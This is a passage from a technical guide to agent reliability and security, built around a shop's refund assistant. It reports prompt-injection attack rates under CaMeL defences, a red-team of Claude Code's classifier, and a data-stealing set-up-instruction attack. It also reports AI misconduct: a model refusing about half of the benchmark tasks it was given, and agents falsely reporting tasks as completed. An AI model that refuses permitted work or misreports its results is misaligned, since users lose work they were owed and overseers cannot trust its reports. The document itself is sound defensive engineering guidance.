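*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most recent figures. It uses AgentDojo, a common benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted injections, and divides each task's tools among several cooperating agents. Each model ran 949 attacked tasks without CaMeL, with CaMeL inside each agent, and with *multi-CaMeL*, the paper's own version, which also protects the messages between agents. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL inside each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The table compares the share of attacks that succeeded against each model without CaMeL to the share of tasks the model completed when there was no attack.

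| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

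The task figures for Fable 5 leave out the 52 of 97 tasks that it refused to do. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it refused them because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

Some attacks still succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent. In all of them, one agent treated a piece of text as untrusted but included it in the task description for the next agent, which took the whole description as an instruction from its user. If the shop had one agent to read emails and another to issue refunds, a sentence in a customer's email could reach the refund agent as an instruction, even though each agent was secure by itself. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by using separate channels for instructions and data.

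Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing the data. If the order record shows that the kettle is under recall, an ordinary agent can look up the recall procedure, but an agent with a fixed program can do so only if the program includes a step for recalls. Fixed programs also caused errors unrelated to attacks. In another benchmark, helper agents that could not find data for the requested period returned data for a nearby one, and the program sometimes used it.

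Newer models lose less performance, probably because they write better programs. But the experiment applied no policies to data, so it tested the separation of planning from reading but not the origin checks. The zeros are also less reassuring than they look because the experiment used a fixed set of attacks.

CaMeL reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks in Foerster and colleagues' benchmark. With CaMeL, it completed 31 of them on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The plans had about 40 branches each, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks, because they had to cover every pop-up and failed click in advance. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run. A variant that called the planner again at every step used 29.6 times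 as many.

### Are training and filters enough?

GPT-5.5's results in the table are the best argument against structural defences. On those attacks, multi-CaMeL lowered the model's task completion by 20.6 percentage points and prevented no successful attacks, because none had succeeded without it. Builders who rely on training and filters expect results like this to become normal. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code with its auto-mode classifier switched on. According to Anthropic's August post, which Willison quotes, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against its three newest models at the time. A member of the Claude Code team wrote that the post should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

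Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so they were not fully independent and the uncertainty is larger. Willison also describes a case he thinks auto mode could not catch. A software package's instructions tell the agent to download files before running the tests, which looks like ordinary set-up work, but the download program steals data.

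*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that builders should treat the model as untrusted whatever its test scores. It conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences inside the model, as they did with image classifiers, though the 2026 results count somewhat against this. The argument about assurance is stronger. A test covers only the attacks its designers thought of, and its result may not hold for the next model. A harness that gives the email no route to the payment tool blocks that line of attack whatever the model or the wording.

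Structural limits also have weaknesses. The same paper says that nobody has a reliable way to turn a user's request into a formal policy, or to confirm that the policy captures what the user meant. Someone also has to write the policies and document what every tool returns, because the planner works without seeing the results. Training and filters leave agents more flexible, but they also leave a risk that is hard to measure and wrongly block some work. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies recommend combining explicit limits on the order of actions and separate "reader" and "actuator" roles with injection filters, which they regard as a partial remedy. They also recommend confining agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

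The choice should depend on how much damage one successful attack could do and on how predictable the task is. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, an assistant that can lose at most $100 per email loses an average of at most 50 cents per hostile email, which the shop may reasonably accept. The same rate is unacceptable for an assistant that can export the customer database, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

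The refund assistant can also follow a fixed plan with little difficulty, since nearly every refund email needs the same four steps. The quarantined model can return just an order number and a reason from a fixed list, the shop's own records can supply the amount and the address, and a clerk can handle any email that doesn't fit. A coding agent often can't set its plan in advance, because it has to read unfamiliar files to learn what to do next. Its operator therefore depends more on training and filters, and should keep customer data and live credentials out of the agent's reach.

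## Tool design

The refund assistant can pay the wrong amount if its refund tool is badly designed, even with a fixed plan and no hostile email. The model chooses a tool and fills in its parameters using only the tool's name, description and parameter list, so it has to guess anything they don't specify.

Suppose the shop's tool is called "refund", is described as "Refunds an order" and takes two parameters, an order number and an optional amount. The customer's $80 kettle was part of a $240 order.

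| Fault | In the shop's tools | Possible result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping tools | "refund", "cancel order" and "issue credit" all give money back | The model cancels the whole order to refund one item | Merge the tools, or explain in each when to use the others |
| Vague description | "Refunds an order" does not mention that a refund also stops undelivered items | The customer never receives the rest of the order | State side effects and limits |
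| Unsafe default | Without an amount, the tool refunds everything | The shop pays $240 for an $80 kettle | Make the amount compulsory |
| Missing unit | The amount is a bare number | The shop pays 80 cents | Make the unit part of the value |
| Unmarked identifier | Order 10482 exists in both the test system and the live one | A test refunds a real customer | Start identifiers with "test" or "live", and have the payment service reject the wrong kind |
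| Error reported as success | The tool returns "OK" whenever the payment service answers, even with a refusal | The customer waits for money that never comes | Return the refund's actual status and amount |

A tool call that returns without an error may still have achieved nothing. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) distinguishes an error-free call from one that has its intended effect in a test of agents that operate a computer. One model wrongly reported success when ending tasks in 21.7% of cases, and another did so in 33.0%.

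### How good tool descriptions are

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets any developer publish a server with tools on it. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, had three small language models grade the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers. Of these descriptions, 97.1% had at least one defect. Limitations were missing or unclear in 89.8%, and parameter explanations in 84.3%. The full description of PayPal's official invoice tool, for example, was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Official servers scored no better than those run by volunteers.

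Those grades measure how well a description follows writing advice, so a low grade doesn't prove that the tool causes wrong calls. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare tool descriptions with the code for 10,831 servers. They counted 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 773 in which it left out a side effect. These faults are more serious than a low grade because a model that follows the description perfectly will still make a wrong call. About 73% of the servers had repeated tool names, which make tools harder to tell apart once an agent connects to several servers.

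Better tool descriptions help agents complete more tasks. When Hasan and colleagues had a model rewrite tool descriptions in full, agents' success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the agents also took 67% more steps, and results got worse in about one case in six. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write descriptions that cover when to use a tool, what it returns, which values it accepts, and how its parameters and other tools depend on each other. GPT-4.1 completed 44.6% of multi-step tasks with these descriptions, compared with 33.5% with the originals.

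The rewriting model infers some of the rules without running the tool. For a tool that rates how walkable a place is, it correctly added that latitude runs from −90 to 90. But it could also invent a refund limit for another tool, so someone should check the new text against the code.

A description can also be too persuasive. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) made models use a tool 7 to 11 times as often by editing only its description. Those models are now old, but ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies still listed the problem in May 2026 and recommended a standard description format without persuasive language. If the shop connects an outside supplier's tool described as the best choice for all payment questions, the model may use it instead of the shop's own.

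### Dollars and cents

Suppose the payment service takes amounts in cents, but the tool's description reads only "amount to refund". To refund $80 for the kettle, the model sends 80, and the service pays $0.80. The service returns "success, amount 80", which the model treats as confirmation, so it tells the customer that $80 is on its way. The shop discovers the error when customers complain.

The reverse mistake costs more. Suppose the shop moves to a new payment service that counts in dollars, and nobody updates the tool. The model correctly follows the old description and sends 8,000 for an $80 payment. The guardrail doesn't catch the error because it also treats the amount as cents, so the new service pays $8,000.

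Renaming the parameter "amount in cents" would help the model. But if the model still sent 80 to mean 80 dollars, the service could not detect the mistake, because 80 is also a valid number of cents. A *typed unit* is part of the value itself. If the service accepts only values with a unit, such as "80.00 USD", it rejects a bare 80 instead of paying the wrong amount.

The payment service should also refuse to refund more than the customer paid for the order. This server-side limit stops the $8,000 payment however the model, the harness and the guardrail handle the amount, but it doesn't stop the 80-cent payment.

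For ordinary refunds, the shop can remove the amount from the tool's inputs. The tool then takes an order and an item, and its code looks up the price. The model can still choose the wrong item, but it can't enter a wrong amount. For partial refunds, such as $20 off for a scratch, the model still has to enter an amount.

### A refund that times out

The harness now sends a correct request for $80. The payment service pays, but its reply gets lost, and the harness reports a timeout to the model. The model tries again, and the customer receives $160. The server-side limit does not block the second payment, because the $160 total is less than the $240 the customer paid.

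A careful model would look up the order's refunds before retrying, which works if the first refund has already gone through. But if the service is still processing it, the lookup shows nothing, the model retries, and both refunds go through.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens in 25,930 runs on simulated services, using nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In most runs, the task explicitly required every action to happen exactly once.

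| What happened to the first request | Runs in which the six strongest models caused a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still in progress when the timeout came | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice and no error appeared | 74% |

Better models have therefore almost solved the first case, while the other two depend mainly on how the service works. Li also proves that checking before a retry can't rule out duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in progress. The agent can't distinguish a delayed request from a lost one until the delayed request takes effect, so an agent that would eventually resend a lost request will also resend a delayed one. When Li simulated delays between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour before checking still led to duplicates in 16% of runs.

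The remedy is a *request key* (engineers usually call it an idempotency key), a unique label for one intended refund. The payment service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again. When Li changed the services to accept a key for every action that needed one, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

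The harness should therefore create the key before the first attempt and attach it to every retry. Leaving this to the model adds risk for no benefit. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid key and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt labelled the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time.

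The key's contents also matter. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent, the type of action, the contents and a block of time. If the harness recomputes the key after the next block has started, the retry counts as a new refund. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) builds the key from selected parameters and, by default, returns the stored result when a key is repeated within 24 hours. If the shop used only the order number and the amount, a customer who returned two $80 kettles from one order on the same day would get only one refund, but the tool would return success for both. A safer key is the return number in the shop's own records, with a separate number for each returned item.

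Builders should also check whether another part of the harness retries failed requests automatically. Many software libraries do this before returning an error to the model. In Li's tests, everything happened exactly once in 72% of runs without these retries and in 50% with them.

The agent's report is little help in finding duplicate refunds, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate. The shop needs to compare its refunds with its returns to find them.

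### Preview and undo

In *preview mode*, a tool describes what a call would do but doesn't carry it out. For the faulty request above, the preview would show "$8,000.00 to the card ending 4417, order total $240.00" and include a code that is valid for a few minutes. The real call must contain that code. The payment service then carries out exactly what the preview showed, or refuses if the order has changed since.

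The payment service has to generate the preview, because a preview written by the harness would show 8,000 as $80 and hide the mistake. The preview also has to be checked. A program can compare every preview with the order, and a manager can review those for large payments.

An *undo period* gives the shop time to cancel a wrong action. If the shop holds each refund for an hour, as suggested earlier, it can cancel a duplicate before any money moves. After that, it would have to ask the customer to return the money. Li counts a duplicate as a failure even if the agent later reverses it, which seems right for payments.

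The undo period creates a new risk if the lookup tool does not show refunds that are on hold, because the model would find no refund and issue another. Such a lookup can be worse than none. Li found that agents caused duplicates in 31% of runs with a fault when the lookup lagged behind, but in only 13% when there was no lookup. Without a lookup, they usually asked a person.

### Changing the environment instead of the model

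Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, tested how much agents improve when only their environment changes, meaning the tools and the systems behind them. They took 50 tasks from each of five benchmarks, which covered airline bookings, retail orders, files, customer records and medical records. From each benchmark, they used 30 tasks to find failures and design repairs, and kept the other 20 to test the repairs on new tasks. They traced each of 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 to the first step that went wrong.

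| Failure | Example | Change to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misses information | It treats part of a patient's history as all of it | The tool states how many records exist and how many it has returned |
| It loses track of where it is | It changes files in the wrong folder | Each reply names the current folder |
| It mishandles a tool's output | It miscalculates an average | The tool also returns common calculations and sorted lists |
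| It breaks a rule of the business | It changes a booking that customers may not change | The tool checks the rule, and lookups show which bookings can change |
| It does not follow the user's instructions | It writes its own version of the requested text | None |
| It runs out of steps or text | It spends several steps fetching a customer's orders | The tool returns the data that agents usually need next |

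Success rates rose by 6.7 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The average gain was 11.8 points on the tasks Song and colleagues had used to design the repairs and 7.0 points on the others. The 7.0-point gain is the better estimate for new tasks, although all three models are now old and newer ones probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes.

The medical result is the most likely to hold for newer models, because even a very capable model can miss data if the tool gives no sign that anything is missing. By default, the tool returned only part of a patient's records, and the agents often did not know this. Among the 30 medical tasks used for design, the repair removed all ten of GPT-4.1's failures to find information. It also exposed another fault, as four tasks then failed because the agent reached its limit on steps or text.

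The results for business rules were weaker. GPT-4.1 broke the airline's rules in three of the 30 design tasks both before and after the changes. The numbers are small, and the benchmarks measure completed tasks, so the study gives little evidence of how much these repairs reduce harm.

The shop's lookup could have the same fault as the medical tool. If it returns only the five latest refunds, it may leave out an earlier refund for the same kettle. Its output should include a note that these are five of nine refunds, and whether the kettle is still eligible for one.

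### Offering many tools

Every tool's definition takes up part of the model's input. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the definitions of 120 network management tools took up more than 166,000 tokens with some models. As the definitions took up more of the input, the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

Strong models may handle long lists of tools well. In *InData* (2025), large models did better with all 100 tools than with only those a question needed, while one very small model improved from 11.1% to 42.8% on easy questions with the short list. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found GPT-4.1 about equally accurate with 10 and 128 tools, but the added tools were random, which made them easy to rule out. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites research in which accuracy fell as similar tools were added. If its model is capable, the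 shop should probably worry more about having three tools for returning money than about the total number of tools.

A single extra tool can also change a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't use it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) gave six models questions they could answer unaided, along with a related tool. The share of questions they answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share fell to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. The shop should therefore repeat its tests after adding a tool, including tests of questions unrelated to the tool.

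### Narrow tools or a command line

A narrow tool does one job, such as refunding one item. A general tool, such as a command line, lets the agent run almost any program and so complete tasks that no narrow tool covers.

Evidence is mixed on whether specialised tools improve agents' performance when a general interface, such as a command line or a screen, is also available. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP tools with a command line on one software task. Agents failed three of 19 runs with each, but failed runs took up 12.9% of the spending with MCP and 2.2% with the command line. The result applies only to services that already have a good command-line program. Agents that control a computer through its screen became more accurate and needed fewer steps when *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) also gave them purpose-built tools. Clicking through menus is slow and error-prone,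 so specialised tools can help more there.

Narrow tools are much easier to check. A guardrail for the item refund tool has to read two fields, and the worst possible call refunds one wrong item. If the agent has a command line and the payment key instead, it could do anything the key allows, and a guardrail would have to determine what an arbitrary program does before it runs.

That advantage disappears if the agent can reach the same service through a general tool. In the comparison of MCP and the command line, agents with MCP tools attached used them exclusively in just 6 of 21 runs. Instructions may not prevent this. In *CodeCompass* (2026), agents ignored a specialised tool in 58% of trials even though the system prompt told them to call it before editing any file.

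The refund assistant has a few predictable jobs, so it needs only narrow tools, but a coding agent usually needs a command line. Its operator can add narrow tools with server-side limits for the few actions that affect production, so the command line needs no live credentials.

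## Workflow design

Even well-designed tools can do harm if the assistant uses them in the wrong order. For example, the refund assistant might pay a customer before comparing the purchase date with the 30-day limit. The check would still detect a late request, but only after the assistant had sent the money.

### Five workflow shapes

| Shape | How it works | Typical fault | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
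| Fixed sequence | Steps run in an order that the builder set | A check comes after the irreversible step | The assistant pays, then finds that the purchase was 45 days ago |
| Router | A first step sorts requests and sends each to a specialised path | Context gets lost at the hand-off | The refund path never learns that the customer has already accepted store credit |
| Loop | The model acts, reads the result and continues until a stopping rule applies | The rule is missing, or retries have no limit | The assistant searches all night for a mistyped order number |
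| Coordinator | One agent divides the task among others and combines their results | Nobody owns a check | The order agent and the payment agent each assume that the other checked the date |
| Peers | Agents exchange messages with no one in charge | The group settles on a wrong answer | Two agents misread a date, and the third drops its correct objection |

Most products combine these shapes. The refund assistant might route a message to the refund path, run a fixed sequence there and use a loop only to search for the order. Agents can also organize themselves into a shape that nobody designed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an Anthropic team of agents that had only messaging tools. When the team worked on mathematical proofs, a dozen agents became sub-leaders between the lead agent and the rest. On another task, the team stayed flat.

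*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports two workflow faults from a forecasting experiment. When agents worked in a fixed sequence, the later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. When agents worked as peers, criticism from the others suppressed a correct minority view.

Hand-offs lose context because the next agent knows only what the message contains. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats this loss as the downside of dividing a task, which lets each agent start with a short, fresh context. The loss can be worse when the agents belong to different organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that separate ownership worsens some known faults, including distortion of a task's scope when one agent delegates it to another.

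The shop can reduce the loss by replacing free-text hand-offs with a form. The form could list the order number, the amount already refunded, each check with its result, and who must do the remaining checks. If a field is empty, the harness rejects the hand-off. This also prevents two agents from each leaving the date check to the other.

### How errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds with probability *a*, errors are independent, and one error spoils the task, a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability *a*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 50-step task 61%.

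Suppose a checker runs after every step and catches 80% of errors, and a retry always fixes the errors it catches. Only the missed errors remain, so the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2% (0.01 × 0.2). A 20-step workflow then succeeds 96% of the time (0.998²⁰), and a 50-step workflow succeeds 90% of the time.

This gain shrinks if the checker makes the same mistakes as the worker, for example because both use the same model or read the same wrong record. Let *s* be the share of the worker's errors that the checker repeats and therefore cannot catch. If the checker still catches 80% of the rest, its overall catch rate is 0.8 × (1 − *s*).

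| Errors that worker and checker share | Overall catch rate | 20 steps succeed | 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 96% | 90% |
| A quarter | 60% | 92% | 82% |
| Half | 40% | 89% | 74% |
| All | 0% | 82% | 61% |

Retries can fail for the same reason as the first attempt. A model that misunderstood a tool's description will probably misunderstand it again, so the checker may reject one attempt after another.

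Voting depends even more on the agents making errors independently. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that if five agents each err 5% of the time, a majority vote errs about 0.1% of the time. They work for Lyzr, a company that builds agents, and they justify assuming independence mainly by the agents' different random seeds. But different seeds don't help when every agent misreads an ambiguous policy in the same way. If all five agents share a mistake in 1% of cases, the vote errs at least 1% of the time, about ten times the calculated rate.

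*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate from a small pilot how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. The simplest way to test a checker is to run it on errors the worker actually made. A catch rate measured on planted errors can be too high, because they may not include the errors that both models make.

The best way to avoid shared errors is to give the checker different evidence. A second model that relies on the first model's summary of an order will repeat any mistake in it. This happened in the Claude cybersecurity incidents, where the transcript monitor repeated the agent's mistake from the agent's written reasoning. A program can avoid the problem by reading the purchase date directly from the order database.

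The formula is too pessimistic where an agent can notice and repair its own mistakes. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diagnosing with Insights* that the first error in a record is often not what made the task fail, because strong agents correct early errors later. Later correction helps with a wrong database search but not with a payment to the wrong person.

### What goes wrong in teams of agents

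The best-known study of such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). They collected 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks. They developed MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups, from a close reading of 150 traces.

| Group | Share of failures | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%); not recognising when to stop (12.4%) |
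| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%); checking partly or not at all (8.2%); stopping early (6.2%) |

Cemri and colleagues also tested whether a better workflow improves results when the model stays the same. In ChatDev, one of the systems they used, agents play the staff of a software company. A subordinate role could end a discussion before its superior had agreed. When they rewrote the role instructions so that only the superior could end the discussion, success on a programming benchmark rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. With a different redesign, which sent work back for review until a senior role approved it or a limit on rounds was reached, the success rate was 40.6%. Gains in a second framework, AG2, were uneven.

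The redesigned ChatDev still failed most of its tasks, so the workflow was only part of the problem. The study used old models, from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and measured failed benchmark tasks rather than harm.

The percentages depend on a language model's labels, since human experts could not read every trace. Experts who applied the taxonomy agreed closely with each other, but this kind of work is hard for models. In Bi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed only 18.15% of failures. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that AI judges disagree about why the same run failed. The list of failure modes is therefore more useful than the exact percentages.

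A builder can make a similar list from a small sample of failed runs. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a sample of 50 out of 3,211 failed runs contained every broad category of fault, but the rarest specific faults appeared only in much larger samples.

### Error amplification by shape

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) compared workflow shapes more systematically. It tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and shape, with the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. The teams usually had three working agents.

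| Shape | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Error amplification in traces | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined without comparison | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus messages between peers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

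Kim and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the text of the traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often, and the last column, which follows from the completion rates, shows that they don't. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if *n* agents work on separate parts and make independent errors, the team's failure rate is at most *n* times that of one agent, so the limit for three agents is 3 times.

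The trace-level figure has other problems. It is highest for the independent agents, although the same study records no coordination failures for them. The figure also did not significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors. The ranking is plausible, because combining outputs without comparing them lets every error through, but the multipliers are not reliable enough to use in a risk estimate.

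The type of task mattered much more than the average differences between workflow shapes. On financial research, a coordinator raised the completion rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study filings, news and operations separately. On a crafting task in the game Minecraft, it lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. The coordinator assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that all the agents could already see, and the extra messages used up the budget.

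Each step of a refund, as in crafting, needs the result of the one before. The shop should therefore use a fixed sequence or one agent, and consider a team of agents only for work that splits into independent parts, such as searching several suppliers' recall notices.

### Will better models make this unimportant?

Stronger models may need fewer checkers and extra agents. If a model's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.99%, a 50-step task succeeds 99.5% of the time without any checker. Strong models also repair their own errors. Kim and colleagues' most robust finding is that extra agents add little once a single agent completes about 45% of tasks.

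Cemri and colleagues argue that a more capable model would not remove all the failure modes they identified. They compare teams of agents to organisations, which can fail badly if the structure is wrong, even when every member is skilled. Their ChatDev experiment supports this argument, but only for models that are now old.

Later results mostly favor single agents over elaborate teams. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) found that a single agent matched or beat a team given the same number of thinking tokens. They argue that summaries passed between agents can only lose information, so a team helps mainly when one agent uses a long context badly or when the team gets more computation. *PACE* (2026), which pooled hundreds of comparisons in November, found that teams scored about 3 percentage points below one agent answering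 in a single pass and 5 points below one that samples several answers. Teams did better on financial research that agents could do in parallel, and worse on sequential planning and software tasks.

Some studies still find gains with newer models. In *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a structured workflow raised GPT-5's score on the Tower of London puzzle from 91% to 98%, and weaker models gained more. The baseline was a single direct answer, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on web research. The best team with each model completed 48% to 50% of tasks, compared with 45% for GPT-5.2 alone and 36% and 34% for two Gemini 3 models alone. Their formula for choosing a team shape picked the wrong one for all three models.

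Checking also remains a weak point. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to newer models that investigate technical problems. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The gap was large for all three models tested, though this doesn't prove that incorrect verification caused the failures.

People also give better models longer tasks. A 5,000-step task with a 99.99% success rate per step succeeds only 61% of the time, the same as a 50-step task at 99%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites a system that solved a million-step task without an error by dividing it into single steps. No agent working alone comes close to solving a task that long without an error.

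Better models will therefore probably make many teams of agents unnecessary, but they will do much less to fix faults in the parts of a workflow that limit what the system can do, because a model cannot make up for a date check that runs after the payment or an approval step that the code skips.

### Approval gates that don't hold

An approval step is also control logic, and its code has to handle a refusal, a late reply or no reply as well as a prompt "yes". The step fails if the workflow mishandles the manager's answer, however carefully the manager read the request.

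| What happens | Faulty logic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The manager refuses | The code checks only that an answer has arrived | The refusal counts as approval |
| The approval service is down | The error handler continues with the next step | The shop pays without a review |
| The agent changes the amount after approval | The approval applies to the conversation, not to the exact request | The manager approves $130 and the shop pays $310 |
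| The harness restarts after a crash | It resumes at the payment step without looking for an approval | A request that was still waiting gets paid |
| Approval and payment run in parallel | The payment does not wait | The manager refuses a refund that has already gone out |

These faults are easy to miss because the gate works in a demonstration, where the manager answers promptly and nothing crashes. The model may also behave correctly in all five cases.

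The most reliable repair is to make the payment service require an approval record. The record specifies the order, the amount and the recipient, works once and expires after a day. Only an explicit "yes" from an authorised manager creates one, so no payment is made after silence, an error or a refusal. The shop can then test the approval check by running each case in the table through it and checking in the payment service whether money moved.

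ChatDev's workflow had a similar fault. It accepted a decision from a role that had no authority to make it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists such confusion over authority as typical of systems with a coordinator. In the shop, a coordinator agent's message that "the manager has approved this" should not count as an approval.

### Where to put checks and checkpoints

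*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches MAST's three groups to three places for checks: the instructions each agent receives, the hand-offs between agents, and the criteria for calling the joint task complete. For a system that acts, the most important place to add is just before each irreversible step, because a check there prevents a loss that the same check at the end would only reveal.

The final check has to cover the whole result. Suppose one agent refunds the $80 kettle and another sends a free replacement. Each follows its own rules, but together they give the customer twice what the policy allows. Only a check that covers both actions can catch this. *MAESTRO* found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, so the check should also read the outcome from the shop's records.

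A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which a task can resume without repeating earlier work. It also limits how far an error spreads if the system validates the state before saving it. Without validation, an error saved in the checkpoint returns each time the task resumes from it. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo actions in the outside world, such as payments. The harness should therefore record each payment and the key that makes a retry safe before sending the payment, then record the result.

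### Budgets and safe stops

Loops need limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents involving deployed agents, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. Telling the model to stop when it finishes is not enough, because failure to recognise the stopping point was one of the most common failure modes in MAST. The harness should count steps, time, money and tool calls, and end the run when any of them reaches its limit.

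Retry limits multiply when several layers each have their own. If the payment library, the harness and the agent each try up to three times, one failing request can go out 27 times. A single retry count shared across the whole task prevents this. Teams of agents also need a shared budget. According to *Avalon-M1*, Kimi's Agent Swarm can run up to 300 sub-agents, so a limit of $2 per agent would allow up to $600 per task.

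A budget that is too tight ends tasks that were going well. Repetition alone is a poor sign that a run is failing. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of failed runs but also in 59% of successful ones. A better rule is to stop the agent when it has made the same call with the same arguments several times and nothing has changed. The shop can set the other limits from its records. If successful refunds almost never need more than 12 tool calls, a limit of 20 leaves some room.

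A *safe stop* ends the run in a state somebody can understand and continue from. Suppose the budget runs out while the assistant is paying 40 recall refunds. The harness blocks new payments, lets the current one finish if possible and gives the manager a list: 17 paid, one uncertain, 22 not started. The manager checks whether the uncertain payment went through before anyone resumes the task. The harness must also report the task as unfinished, so that no later step sends all 40 customers a notice that their refunds are on the way.

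The model also needs a working way to stop, which Claude Opus 4.6 lacked when its exit command failed. The shop should give its assistant a "cannot complete" tool that passes the case to a person, and test that tool as thoroughly as the refund tool.

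## System prompts as policy

A "cannot complete" tool only helps if the assistant uses it at the right moments, and the shop normally uses a sentence in the system prompt to tell it when. That sentence makes correct use more likely but can't guarantee it, because the model's training determines how much weight the model gives it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that nobody programs a system prompt's priority directly, although people often compare it to privileges in computing. Models learn this priority from examples, so they sometimes get it wrong.

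### How models learn to rank instructions

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) describes the ranking of instructions that OpenAI uses and a method for training models to follow it. OpenAI's system message has the highest priority, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's messages and finally tool results. The shop's system prompt belongs to the developer level. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with every higher-ranked one. If the shop forbids refunds above $100, and a customer asks for a $130 refund and a reply in Spanish, the model should refuse the refund but write its reply in Spanish.

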